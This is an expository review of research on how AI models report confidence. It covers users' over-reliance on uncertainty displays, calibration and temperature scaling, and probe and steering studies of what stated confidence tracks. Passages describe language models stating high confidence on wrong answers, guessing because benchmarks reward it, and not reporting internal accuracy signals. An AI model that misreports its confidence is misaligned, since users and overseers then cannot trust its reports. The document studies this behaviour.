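A long answer can mix solid and doubtful claims, and a single confidence figure of 70% doesn't show whether the doubt concerns the central claim or a minor detail. Designers might instead attach confidence to parts of the answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three levels of detail with 192 people, 48 in each of four groups. Participants answered eight difficult medical questions using pre-written responses from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. They could also follow links in the responses or search the web.

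One group of participants saw no uncertainty information. A second saw a bar showing the model's stated uncertainty about its whole answer. For a third, the researchers had the model divide its answer into a central claim and arguments for and against it, and state its uncertainty about each. This group saw these as a diagram of linked boxes. A fourth saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red.

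The shading came from token probabilities. If a word consists of several tokens, the display averages the logarithms of their probabilities, converts the average back to a probability and subtracts it from 1:

```
uncertainty of a word = 1 − exp[(log p_1 + ... + log p_k) / k]
```

Here p_1 to p_k are the probabilities of the word's k tokens. A two-token word with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 would have an uncertainty of 0.4. This figure measures how predictable the word was, which is only loosely related to whether the claim is true. A model may split its probability between two equally good adjectives, making either one look uncertain, and may assign a high probability to a false dose.

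| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the model | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Each step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Shading individual words made people agree with the model more. Agreement rose from 52% to 57% when the model was wrong and from 83% to 89% when it was right, which would explain why accuracy did not improve. Villavicencio and colleagues think the word-level cues reassured people. Readers may assume an answer is mostly right if most of its words are unshaded. Some participants said the shading showed them where to check, while others called it visual noise.

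None of the displays had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps partly because of the quality of the scores. The researchers checked that the three displays did not obviously contradict one another, but they did not select the model's scores for quality, because they wanted to reproduce what current systems offer. They note that such scores often stay high when the answer is wrong. The experiment is therefore a fair test of scores that a designer could easily add to a chatbot today, but not of what accurate scores could achieve.

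### When a score replaces checking

Step-level scores left agreement unchanged but reduced checking. Participants who saw them clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They also reported relying more on the AI. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the uncertainty display as an internal form of verification and no longer felt they needed outside sources.

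When a system is opaque, readers are in particular danger of treating its confidence score as an independent check. A link leads to a source that someone else wrote, but a model's score for its own argument comes from the same process as the argument. If the model has learned something false, it may support it with a false argument and give both high confidence.

In this experiment, however, searching less may have done little harm. People with step-level scores searched on about 16% of the questions the model got right and 34% of those it got wrong. The group without scores searched on 34% of questions overall, with no significant difference between those the model got right and those it got wrong. Step-level scores thus seem to have reduced searching mainly where the model was right, and they did not significantly lower accuracy. People's searches were also not very effective. One participant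 reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right.

The scores may not have caused the drop in checking. The diagram also laid out arguments for and against the answer, which could have made the case look thorough regardless of the scores. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool had summarised "all key information". Testing the same diagram without scores would separate the two explanations. The other displays have a similar problem because each used a different layout, and the word-level display also used a different method of estimating uncertainty.

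Plain hedges seem to make people check more. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who saw first-person hedges reported using their own web search for 34% of hedged responses and 23% of unhedged ones. A hedge gives readers a reason to look elsewhere without adding anything on the screen for them to study.

### Physicians and citations

Nearly all of this evidence comes from laypeople, but Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. The physicians used CORA, an assistant built on Meta's open model Llama 4 Scout that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited source supported it, and could then revise. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After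 seeing CORA's answers, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

CORA showed no confidence score, but the apparent support from its citations worked much like one. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question found at least one source supportive, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. Treated as a confidence score with two levels, citation support has an AUC of about 0.70.

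Physicians who had started with a wrong answer adopted CORA's right one in 77% of cases if they thought a source supported it, and in 34% if they did not. When physicians had started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a source supported it. Fregosi and colleagues found a similar result with misleading labels in their logic-puzzle experiment. Even specialists find it harder to reject a wrong answer when it comes with a cue that is usually right.

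The comparison is based on 48 decisions, and it doesn't prove that the citations caused the errors. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians to judge the sources separately from the answer, but a physician who already finds an answer convincing may judge its sources more favorably.

Inconsistencies in a model's explanation can warn readers that its answer may be wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the accompanying explanation contained inconsistencies. As models' explanations become more consistent, this cue may disappear faster than the wrong answers do.

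### What short studies with fixed answers leave out

Kim, Steyvers, Villavicencio and their colleagues all showed people answers prepared in advance. This let them compare groups fairly, but participants could not converse with the model. A real user can ask a model whether it is sure, request a source or rephrase the question, and the model may then change its answer or tone. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that conversation and complex text make over-reliance harder to measure with traditional methods. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) instead had people in a laboratory work with a model and a search engine side by side. The researchers planted plausible false information in the model's responses and measured how much of it reached people's final work. This design can detect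 partial reliance that a yes-or-no question would miss.

Open-ended tasks also allow errors that no score or red shading on the text can reveal, such as a step the model left out. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat. In one study, 200 people could request advice written by GPT-4, and in another, the researchers randomly chose which of 300 people received it. The researchers had removed one important step from each piece of advice. People who took or relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans but tended to miss the omitted step. In the second study, receiving the advice also raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves.

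The sessions were also short, at about 20 minutes for Kim and colleagues' participants and 24 for Villavicencio and colleagues', with eight questions each. Sessions this short cannot show whether people who use a model daily learn which of its hedges to heed or instead stop noticing the hedges. People may also check more carefully when the symptoms are their own.

The medical experiments also had the AI answer half the questions wrong. This gives researchers enough errors to study, but it makes distrust more useful than it would be with a more accurate model. Newer models are likely to get more of these questions right. According to the break-even figures from Kim and colleagues' data, hedges unrelated to a model's errors would then do more harm than good.

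## How well machines' reported confidence matches their accuracy

Researchers can test a machine's confidence scores without human users by running the machine on cases with known answers. Many image classifiers and language models have been overconfident in such tests. Engineers can often correct the scores afterwards, but a correction that works on one set of cases may fail on another.

### Overconfident classifiers

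Older neural networks were better calibrated. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) cite a 2005 finding by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no tasks. They compared two networks on small images from 100 categories to show how far this had changed. A five-layer network of an old design had an ECE of 0.05. A 110-layer network was more accurate but less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.17.

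Training may explain part of the problem, because it penalises a network for giving the correct category a low probability. Once a large network sorts nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce the penalty by becoming more confident about them. It is then just as confident about new images, where it makes more mistakes. Engineers have little reason to stop training earlier, because accuracy may still be improving. In one training run, a network's error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities were getting worse.

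### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues tried several corrections and found that the simplest, temperature scaling, was often the most effective. A classifier first computes a raw score for each category and then converts the raw scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same number T, the temperature, before the conversion:

```
probability of category k = exp(z_k / T) / [exp(z_1 / T) + ... + exp(z_K / T)]
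```

Here z_k is the raw score for category k, and K is the number of categories. Setting T to 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a larger T moves them closer together.

To choose T, an engineer needs cases with known answers that were not used to train the network. Suppose a network gives each of 100 such photographs raw scores of 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox. It labels all of them as cats, but only 74 show cats, while 16 show dogs and 10 show foxes. The penalty for each photograph is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network assigned to the correct animal.

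| T | Cat | Dog | Fox | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% | 0.95 |
| 2 | 73.6% | 16.4% | 10.0% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 61.3% | 22.5% | 16.2% | 0.78 |

A temperature of 2 gives the lowest penalty of the three, and the network's confidence of 73.6% almost matches its accuracy of 74%. The network still predicts "cat" every time, because dividing all the raw scores by the same number does not change which one is highest. In a real dataset, the raw scores differ from case to case, and a single temperature must be chosen for all the cases.

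For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.165 to 0.013. A method with thousands of adjustable numbers raised the ECE to 0.255 because it fitted the quirks of the small set of cases that the researchers had set aside for the correction.

Like other forms of recalibration, temperature scaling does little to improve discrimination. On a yes-or-no task, it keeps the cases in the same order of confidence, so the AUC does not change.

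### When the data change

A temperature that suits one set of cases may not suit later ones. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested this by training networks on ordinary images, then distorting the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. They also trained networks to predict clicks on online advertisements, then replaced some entries in the test records at random.

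The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) across the altered versions of two datasets. A quarter of the versions had an error at or above the upper quartile.

| Method | Images, median | Images, upper quartile | Advertisements, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.113 |
| Average of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.100 |

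Temperature scaling still improved calibration on the distorted images, but large calibration errors remained on the most distorted ones. It made calibration slightly worse on the advertisements. Averaging the probabilities of ten separately trained networks worked better on the images, and Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit. On the advertisements, the average had about the same calibration error as a single uncorrected network.

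Networks can also report high confidence on completely unfamiliar inputs. Those trained to read handwritten digits often did so for images that contained no digit. A digit classifier has to divide its probability among ten digits, with no category for "none of these".

Both papers tested networks that are now old, so their figures may not hold for current classifiers. Engineers have also developed other versions of temperature scaling, including one cited in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) that adapts the temperature to each input. Any correction still needs checking against recent cases with known answers. A hospital that buys a new scanner, for example, can't assume a temperature chosen on the old scanner's images will still work.

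### What training does to token probabilities

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that this stage should produce fairly well-calibrated probabilities. If the model could improve its predictions just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down, training would normally have made that change already. Training did not keep the image classifiers calibrated on new images, probably because they had almost memorised their training images, so their performance on those images was a poor guide to their performance on others.

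Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model's token probabilities were well calibrated after the first stage of training but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward some answers over others.

Even a calibrated model can write falsehoods. If it has never seen a person's birthday, it may spread its probability over all 365 dates and then write one of them. The reader sees a definite date, but a confidence score based on token probabilities could show that the model gave that date only about a 1 in 365 chance. Kalai and colleagues prove that such errors are hard to avoid during pretraining. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

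### Small models that are nearly always certain

When asked how confident they are, small models often give the same high number for every answer. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, gave seven freely available models 524 trivia questions, with a short instruction to state their confidence from 0 to 100 after each answer. The models had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

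On average, the models reported at least 95% confidence for 91.7% of their answers, although they answered only 59% to 76% of the questions correctly. The model that reported such high confidence least often still did so for 72% of its answers. Two models never reported confidence below 50%. Confidence scores only weakly distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, with AUCs of 0.53 to 0.68, and this limited discrimination came from the few answers with lower confidence.

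As with the invented machine A in the first section, recalibration could lower the typical figure but not show which answers deserved more doubt.

Cacioli also offered the models ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Five of the seven models then got fewer than 5% of the questions right. They were told to classify "the answer above" without any reasoning, which may have stopped them from answering the question. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether words work better than numbers.

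Token probabilities also barely predicted the models' stated confidence, partly because that confidence hardly varied. The experiment used only one short numerical prompt and had each model always choose its most probable next token, so a different prompt might produce more varied scores. Model size may also matter, since Kumaran and colleagues, whom Cacioli cites, found more graded stated confidence in a model with 27 billion parameters.

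### Stated confidence, token probabilities and repeated answers

The best measure of a model's confidence may depend on whether the user needs calibration or discrimination. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Tian and colleagues that models trained on human feedback often state confidence that is better calibrated than their raw token probabilities. But token probabilities can still discriminate better between right and wrong answers.

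*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on 1,000 trivia questions. The model's stated confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.55 (0.5 is chance). A measure of how evenly the model spread its probability over the possible first tokens did better, with an AUC of 0.70.

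Cacioli also reports an AUC of 0.999 for a measure based on ten repeated answers. That figure is little evidence of how well agreement among answers works as a confidence score, because the measure seems to count how many of the ten matched the answer key, which a user who needs a confidence score would not have. On another 2,000 questions, the model got all ten answers wrong more than a third of the time, and agreement alone would have been misleading wherever those wrong answers matched each other.

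Scoring a model's confidence by how often its repeated answers agree would have worked in one example from Kalai and colleagues and failed in another. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates, so its confidence score would have been low. They also asked it ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always answered 2 or 3. Both answers are wrong, but one of them must have come up at least five times, which would have given it a confidence score of 50% or more.

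### Harder questions, similar confidence

Larger models can be well calibrated on one test and badly calibrated on another. Wang and colleagues tested ten models from 2025 on several sets of questions. The table compares five of them on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on 128 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which is much harder.

| Model | Average confidence, GPQA | Average confidence, HLE | ECE, GPQA | ECE, HLE |
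|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94% | 89% | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 mini | 86% | 69% | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 nano | 68% | 51% | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 84% | 77% | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 92% | 91% | 0.26 | 0.83 |

Every model was less confident on HLE, but none lowered its confidence nearly enough to match its drop in accuracy. If Gemini 3 Flash was overconfident at every confidence level, its figures imply an accuracy of about 88% on GPQA and 38% on HLE. Its average confidence fell by only about six points.

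Gemini's confidence scores on GPQA needed little adjustment, so temperature scaling or a similar correction based on them would have left it badly overconfident on HLE. A doctor who reads that a model is well calibrated on exam questions therefore can't assume the same for an unusual patient.

The HLE figures are approximate because there were few questions and another language model judged which answers were right. Several of the ten models were the smaller, cheaper versions in their makers' ranges, so the results may not hold for the flagship models of 2026.

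### Whether models act on their confidence

Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether models use their stated confidence when they decide whether to answer. They told each model that a right answer would earn one point, a wrong answer would lose λ points, and abstaining would score zero. If the model's chance of being right is c, its expected score for answering is

```
expected score = c − (1 − c) × λ
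```

If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and not answering earns zero, a model's expected score for answering is above zero only when its confidence c is greater than λ / (1 + λ). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% confident. With a penalty of 9 the threshold is 90%, and with a penalty of 100 it is just over 99%.

The models answered almost every question, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. A model that is 90% confident and faces a penalty of 100 should expect to lose 9.1 points by answering. On HLE, with penalties of 10 or more, the models made the choice implied by their stated confidence on only 12% to 62% of questions. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

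Their stated confidence also changed little as the penalty for a mistake rose. That part is reasonable, since the penalty doesn't affect the chance of making a mistake.

Wang and colleagues then calculated how each model would have scored if a separate program had applied the threshold to its stated confidence. They rescaled the points so that a model that got everything wrong would score close to −1 and a model that never answered would score 0. With high penalties on HLE, the program would have raised DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking's score from −0.61 to −0.03 and GPT-5 nano's from −0.69 to just below zero.

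This shows that the models' stated confidence contained useful information that they did not act on. Wang and colleagues say models often have information that an answer may be wrong but fail to use it. On HLE, though, the stated confidence was far too high. Even with the threshold, all ten models would have scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may not match the estimate, if any, that guides its decision to answer.

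The models' failure to abstain matters less to people who can see the confidence score, because they can set their own threshold for accepting an answer. It matters more when a program acts on a model's answers automatically, or when users see no score and assume the model would decline to answer if it were unsure.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues blame much of this behaviour on how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, while one that answers "I don't know" has none. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but might still score it below a flawed answer.

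OpenAI's 2025 summary of the paper *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined to answer 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. GPT-5 thinking mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. O4-mini would rank higher on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. If each wrong answer lost a point, o4-mini would score −51 out of 100 and GPT-5 thinking mini would score −4.

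The comparison also shows that developers can reduce guessing while losing little accuracy, although the usual leaderboards don't reward it. Guessing may be easier to reduce in models that reason for longer. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, two early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, declined to answer more often than GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o did.

Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to state a confidence target in their instructions. For example, a model might be told to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, because a wrong answer loses nine points. Wang and colleagues' test used the same arithmetic but stated only the penalty. The models in that test largely ignored the penalties, so new instructions may have little effect unless developers also train models to follow them.

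This theory explains why a model would guess but not why it would claim to be 95% confident in its guess. Most of the benchmarks grade only the answer, so a model could guess and report low confidence without losing points. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes another incentive. Human raters, whose preferences guide training, often favour confident, fluent answers over hedged ones. Steyvers and colleagues proposed a similar incentive for models' persuasive prose.

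The evidence for both causes is indirect. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best strategy under right-or-wrong grading, but they do not prove that this grading made current models overconfident. The charts for GPT-4 fit either explanation, because reinforcement learning could have damaged calibration in several ways.

### Training a model to report doubt

Developers could reward accurate confidence directly, for example by using the Brier score as a penalty. The score is the squared difference between the reported confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If it reports 60%, its expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If it reports 95%, the expected penalty rises to 0.36. The expected penalty is always lowest when the model reports its true chance of being right. Cacioli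 cites ConfTuner, a 2025 method that trains language models with a penalty of this kind.

Cacioli's own experiment used a simpler approach and at first failed. He had Gemma 3 4B answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times and turned the number of right answers into a target confidence. The target was 5% if the model got none right and 95% if it got all ten right. He then trained the model on its most common answer to each question, together with the target.

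Cacioli had preregistered the experiment, publishing his plan before collecting the results. To avoid teaching the model falsehoods, he kept only the 1,107 questions where the model's most common answer was right. After this training, the AUC of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.55 to 0.51 on new questions. Nearly all the remaining confidence targets were high, so the model had almost no examples of when to express doubt.

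In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli trained the model again on all 2,000 questions. The AUC rose to 0.77, higher than the 0.70 for the original model's token probabilities. He then trained another copy with the same targets assigned to questions at random, and its AUC was 0.50. The improvement therefore came from matching the targets to the right questions, not just from practice at writing percentages.

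The trained model almost always reported either 5% or 95% confidence. It was right on 22% of the answers with 5% confidence and on 77% of those with 95%, which gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.18, down from roughly 0.4 before training. Engineers could remove most of the remaining error by displaying 22% and 77% instead, but the model would still have only two levels of confidence.

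Training also lowered the model's accuracy on new trivia questions from 57% to 50%. The wrong answers in the training data probably weren't the main reason, because the first version was trained only on correct answers and its accuracy fell just as much. For a user who needs correct answers, the lower accuracy could outweigh the benefit of better warnings about errors.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the AUC rose only from 0.54 to 0.62. The model's accuracy rose from 54% to 77%, a surprisingly large gain from training on trivia. The trained model also wrote its answers in a different format, which may account for part of the gain. Cacioli calls the successful result exploratory and says it needs replication because it comes from one small model and one training run.

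## What a language model's confidence report reflects inside the model

When a language model writes "90% confident", most users will read the figure as the chance that the answer is right. But it could reflect something else, such as how likely the model is to stick to the answer. Researchers can investigate what the figure reflects in open models because they can read and change the activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for every token.

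*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares stated confidence with measures based on the models' own outputs, such as token probabilities, in 30 models. On individual questions, the two were weakly related on average, but more strongly related on easier questions. The paper describes stated confidence as a "lossy channel", which passes on only part of a signal. A weak link could mean that stated confidence is a noisy version of the evidence for the answer, or that it also contains something unrelated to that evidence.

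### Confidence and the choice to commit

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, separated these possibilities with a method from animal research. In the original experiments, a rodent judges a mixture of smells, then either waits for a delayed reward or gives up and starts again. Kumaran, who works at Google DeepMind, gave language models a similar choice in three steps:

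1. The model answers a question.
2. In a separate prompt, it sees the question and its answer and rates how likely the answer is to be right. It uses either one of ten verbal labels or a number from 0 to 100.
3. In another prompt, it sees the question and answer again and either gives the answer to a user (a fictitious one) or abstains, in which case the response becomes "I don't know".

The rating prompt did not mention the later choice. Kumaran also calculated confidence in each answer from its token probabilities and corrected it by temperature scaling on a separate set of questions.

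The first tests used four models that answered without reasoning first: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. Each answered a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA and a set of harder science questions with ten options, which made eight combinations of model and test. For each measure of confidence, Kumaran calculated how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, and how well it separated the answers that the model later gave from those it withheld. The difference is the gap:

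```
gap = AUC for giving or withholding the answer − AUC for right or wrong
```

| Measure of confidence | AUC for right or wrong | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, as a label | 0.53–0.65 | +0.13 |
| Stated, as a number | 0.51–0.68 | +0.20 |
| Token probabilities | 0.62–0.80 | +0.02 |

Stated confidence predicted what the model would do with its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well. (The median for numbers leaves out one combination, in which Gemma 4 answered "100" more than 98% of the time.)

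The models abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones in all eight combinations, but only by 3 to 22 percentage points. The prompt for the last step included a call for caution and a warning that some questions had no correct option. With a neutral prompt, the models abstained less, but the pattern of gaps stayed the same.

This result is compatible with the test by Wang and colleagues, in which models almost never abstained, because a model can withhold mainly its least confident answers and still withhold far too few. Kumaran measured which answers models withheld, while Wang and colleagues measured whether models abstained as often as the penalties required.

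### Removing the evidence for the answer

Stated confidence can predict abstention better than correctness even when it contains only an estimate of correctness, so a gap between the two does not prove that it contains anything else. Suppose a model reports 60% confidence on 100 answers and 80% on another 100, and both figures are accurate. If it abstains whenever it reports 60%, its confidence predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUC of 1. The AUC for correctness is only 0.62, a gap of 0.38, because many of the 60% answers are right and some of the 80% answers are wrong.

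Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. For each combination of model and test, Kumaran fitted a straight line predicting stated confidence from token-probability confidence, then kept only the remainder, which is the stated confidence minus the prediction. If answers with a token-probability confidence of 70% usually receive a stated confidence of 85%, such an answer has a remainder of +10 points when the model rates it at 95% and −10 when the model rates it at 75%. Kumaran also did the reverse, removing the part of token-probability confidence that stated confidence could predict. The table shows the median results for confidence stated as a label.

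| What remains | AUC for giving or withholding | AUC for right or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, without the part that token probabilities predict | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Token probabilities, without the part that stated confidence predicts | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The remainder of stated confidence still predicted the model's choice in all eight combinations, but on average it did not help tell right answers from wrong ones. The remainder of the token probabilities helped predict both the model's choice and whether its answer was right. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence combines some evidence about the answer with a separate signal of readiness to commit to it.

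The second part of that conclusion goes a little beyond the data. A model might misjudge an answer in the same way when it rates its confidence and when it chooses whether to abstain. The remainder of the score would then predict the choice but not correctness, even if both steps were attempts to estimate correctness. The rating and the choice are also similar tasks, since the model looks back at a finished answer in both, whereas the token probabilities come from when it produces the answer. Kumaran accepts that an estimate can be inaccurate and still count as confidence. The two interpretations have much the same consequence for a user, because the remainder does not help to identify wrong answers.

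### Models that reason first

Kumaran then tested four reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its reasoning mode. Their accuracy ranged from 7% to 94% across four tests, including Humanity's Last Exam. Stated confidence predicted the choice to commit better than it predicted correctness in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and test, with a median gap of +0.16.

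Token probabilities are a weaker standard of comparison here because, by the end of a long chain of thought, a model often gives its chosen answer a probability close to 1 whether it is right or wrong. On two of the tests, Kumaran avoided this by cutting the reasoning off at 95% of its length and asking for the current answer. Even so, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did in four of the seven combinations where both were available. A user of a reasoning model may therefore have nothing better than stated confidence, even though much of it tracks something else.

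The weaker standard also makes the residual analysis less conclusive. After Kumaran controlled for token probabilities and answer correctness, stated confidence kept a median of 87% of its power to predict the model's choice. Some of that remaining power could still come from evidence about the answer that the token probabilities didn't capture.

### When the model forms its confidence

A language model could work out its confidence only when asked, or it could assess each answer as it finishes writing it and look up the result later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found evidence for the second account, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. In their prompts, a line break followed the answer, and the request for a rating came later. The model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break cannot depend on a request it has not yet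 reached.

The researchers changed those activations, mainly through activation steering, and measured the effect on the rating. Activation steering adds a chosen pattern of numbers to the activations while the model runs. They took the pattern from the difference between high-confidence and low-confidence answers. Adding it at the line break raised or lowered the model's later rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the last token before the rating, the effect peaked in layers 30 to 35. Adding the pattern at the token just after the line break had no effect on the rating.

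They also copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence answer into the processing of a high-confidence one. The confidence rating fell, although the text of the question and answer had not changed. Copying from another high-confidence answer caused much less disruption.

Kumaran and colleagues also cut the connection that carries information from the line break to the rating position, which changed about 21% of ratings. Cutting the connection from the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than cutting the connection from an irrelevant token. The model therefore seems to retrieve an assessment it has already made. But most ratings survived each cut, and they say other mechanisms may contribute.

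The stored assessment also contains more than the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in the model's ratings, and the activations at the line break explained considerably more. Kumaran and colleagues call this "a richer evaluation of answer quality", but in the same model, stated confidence was no more accurate than the average token probability of the answer (AUC of 0.71 versus 0.75). Kumaran's later experiments suggest that much of the additional content concerns commitment.

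### Commitment inside Gemma 4

To see what the stored assessment contains, Kumaran trained probes on Gemma 4 31B. A probe is a small program that learns to predict something from a model's activations. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form for predicting correctness:

```
P(answer is right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))
```

Here h is the list of activations at one layer and one token, w is a list with one weight per activation, and b is a constant. Engineers record the activations on questions with known answers, adjust w and b until the formula separates right answers from wrong ones as well as possible, and then test it on questions they held back. More complicated probes did no better in that paper.

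Kumaran trained one probe to predict whether Gemma 4's answer was correct and another to predict whether the model would later give that answer to the user or abstain. Both probes used activations from the token just after the answer, before the model had seen the prompt about abstaining. The probe for the later choice reached an AUC of 0.94. The probe for correctness reached 0.66, about the same as Kumaran got by combining the two kinds of stated confidence with the token probabilities. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the AUCs were 0.68 for the later choice and 0.53 for correctness, so most of the signal about the later choice appears after the model answers.

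The first probe's outputs also formed two separate clusters rather than a smooth range. The smaller cluster contained 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% that the model later withheld. Apparently, whether Gemma 4 would withhold an answer is nearly determined by the time it finishes writing it.

A probe can detect a pattern that the model never uses, so Kumaran also steered the model. Kumaran calculated one steering pattern as the difference in average activations between the 100 answers with the highest stated confidence and the 100 with the lowest, and a second in the same way using token-probability confidence. The two patterns overlapped, so Kumaran removed the overlap from the first and added the remainder to Gemma 4's activations just before the model committed to an answer or abstained. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering with the pattern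 specific to token probabilities also changed how often it abstained.

This is direct evidence that something specific to stated confidence can influence the choice, but it has several limits:

- Pushing towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 already abstained so rarely that the rate could not fall much further.
- The test covered one model and one set of questions, with 200 answers in each condition.
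- Kumaran did not attempt it in Gemma 3, where the two patterns were too similar to separate cleanly.
- A pattern that researchers add can change a choice without being what normally determines it. Kumaran also does not claim that the written rating causes the later choice, only that both draw on a shared internal state.

### A signal for accuracy that the report leaves out

A model whose stated confidence tracks correctness poorly might still compute a better estimate without reporting it. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for such an estimate in three families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer every question 50 times and trained a probe to predict the share of right answers from the activations at the end of the question. In one Qwen model, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with that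 share. A second probe predicted the model's stated confidence.

Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The similarity between the two probes in the Qwen model stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Kumaran found a similar value, −0.01, between correctness and commitment in Gemma 4.

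Miao and Ungar conclude that models have the information needed for accurate confidence reports but fail to use it. The near-zero figures are weaker evidence than they may look, because activations have thousands of dimensions, and two random directions in such a space are also nearly at right angles. Miao and Ungar checked this by comparing larger sets of directions and found the two signals about as far apart as random ones, which supports their claim that the model represents accuracy and confidence separately. But signals with separate directions can still rise and fall together from question to question, so the angle alone does not show how badly stated confidence tracks accuracy.

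The relationship also depended on the prompt. The directions for high confidence and high accuracy partly agreed when the model only rated its confidence, with a similarity of up to +0.26, but the similarity fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt also asked it to solve the problem. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the effort of solving a problem interferes with the assessment. But their combined prompt asked for the rating first, so written reasoning cannot have caused the reversal. Whatever the cause, a user who asks for an answer and a confidence figure in one message may get a worse figure than one who asks separately.

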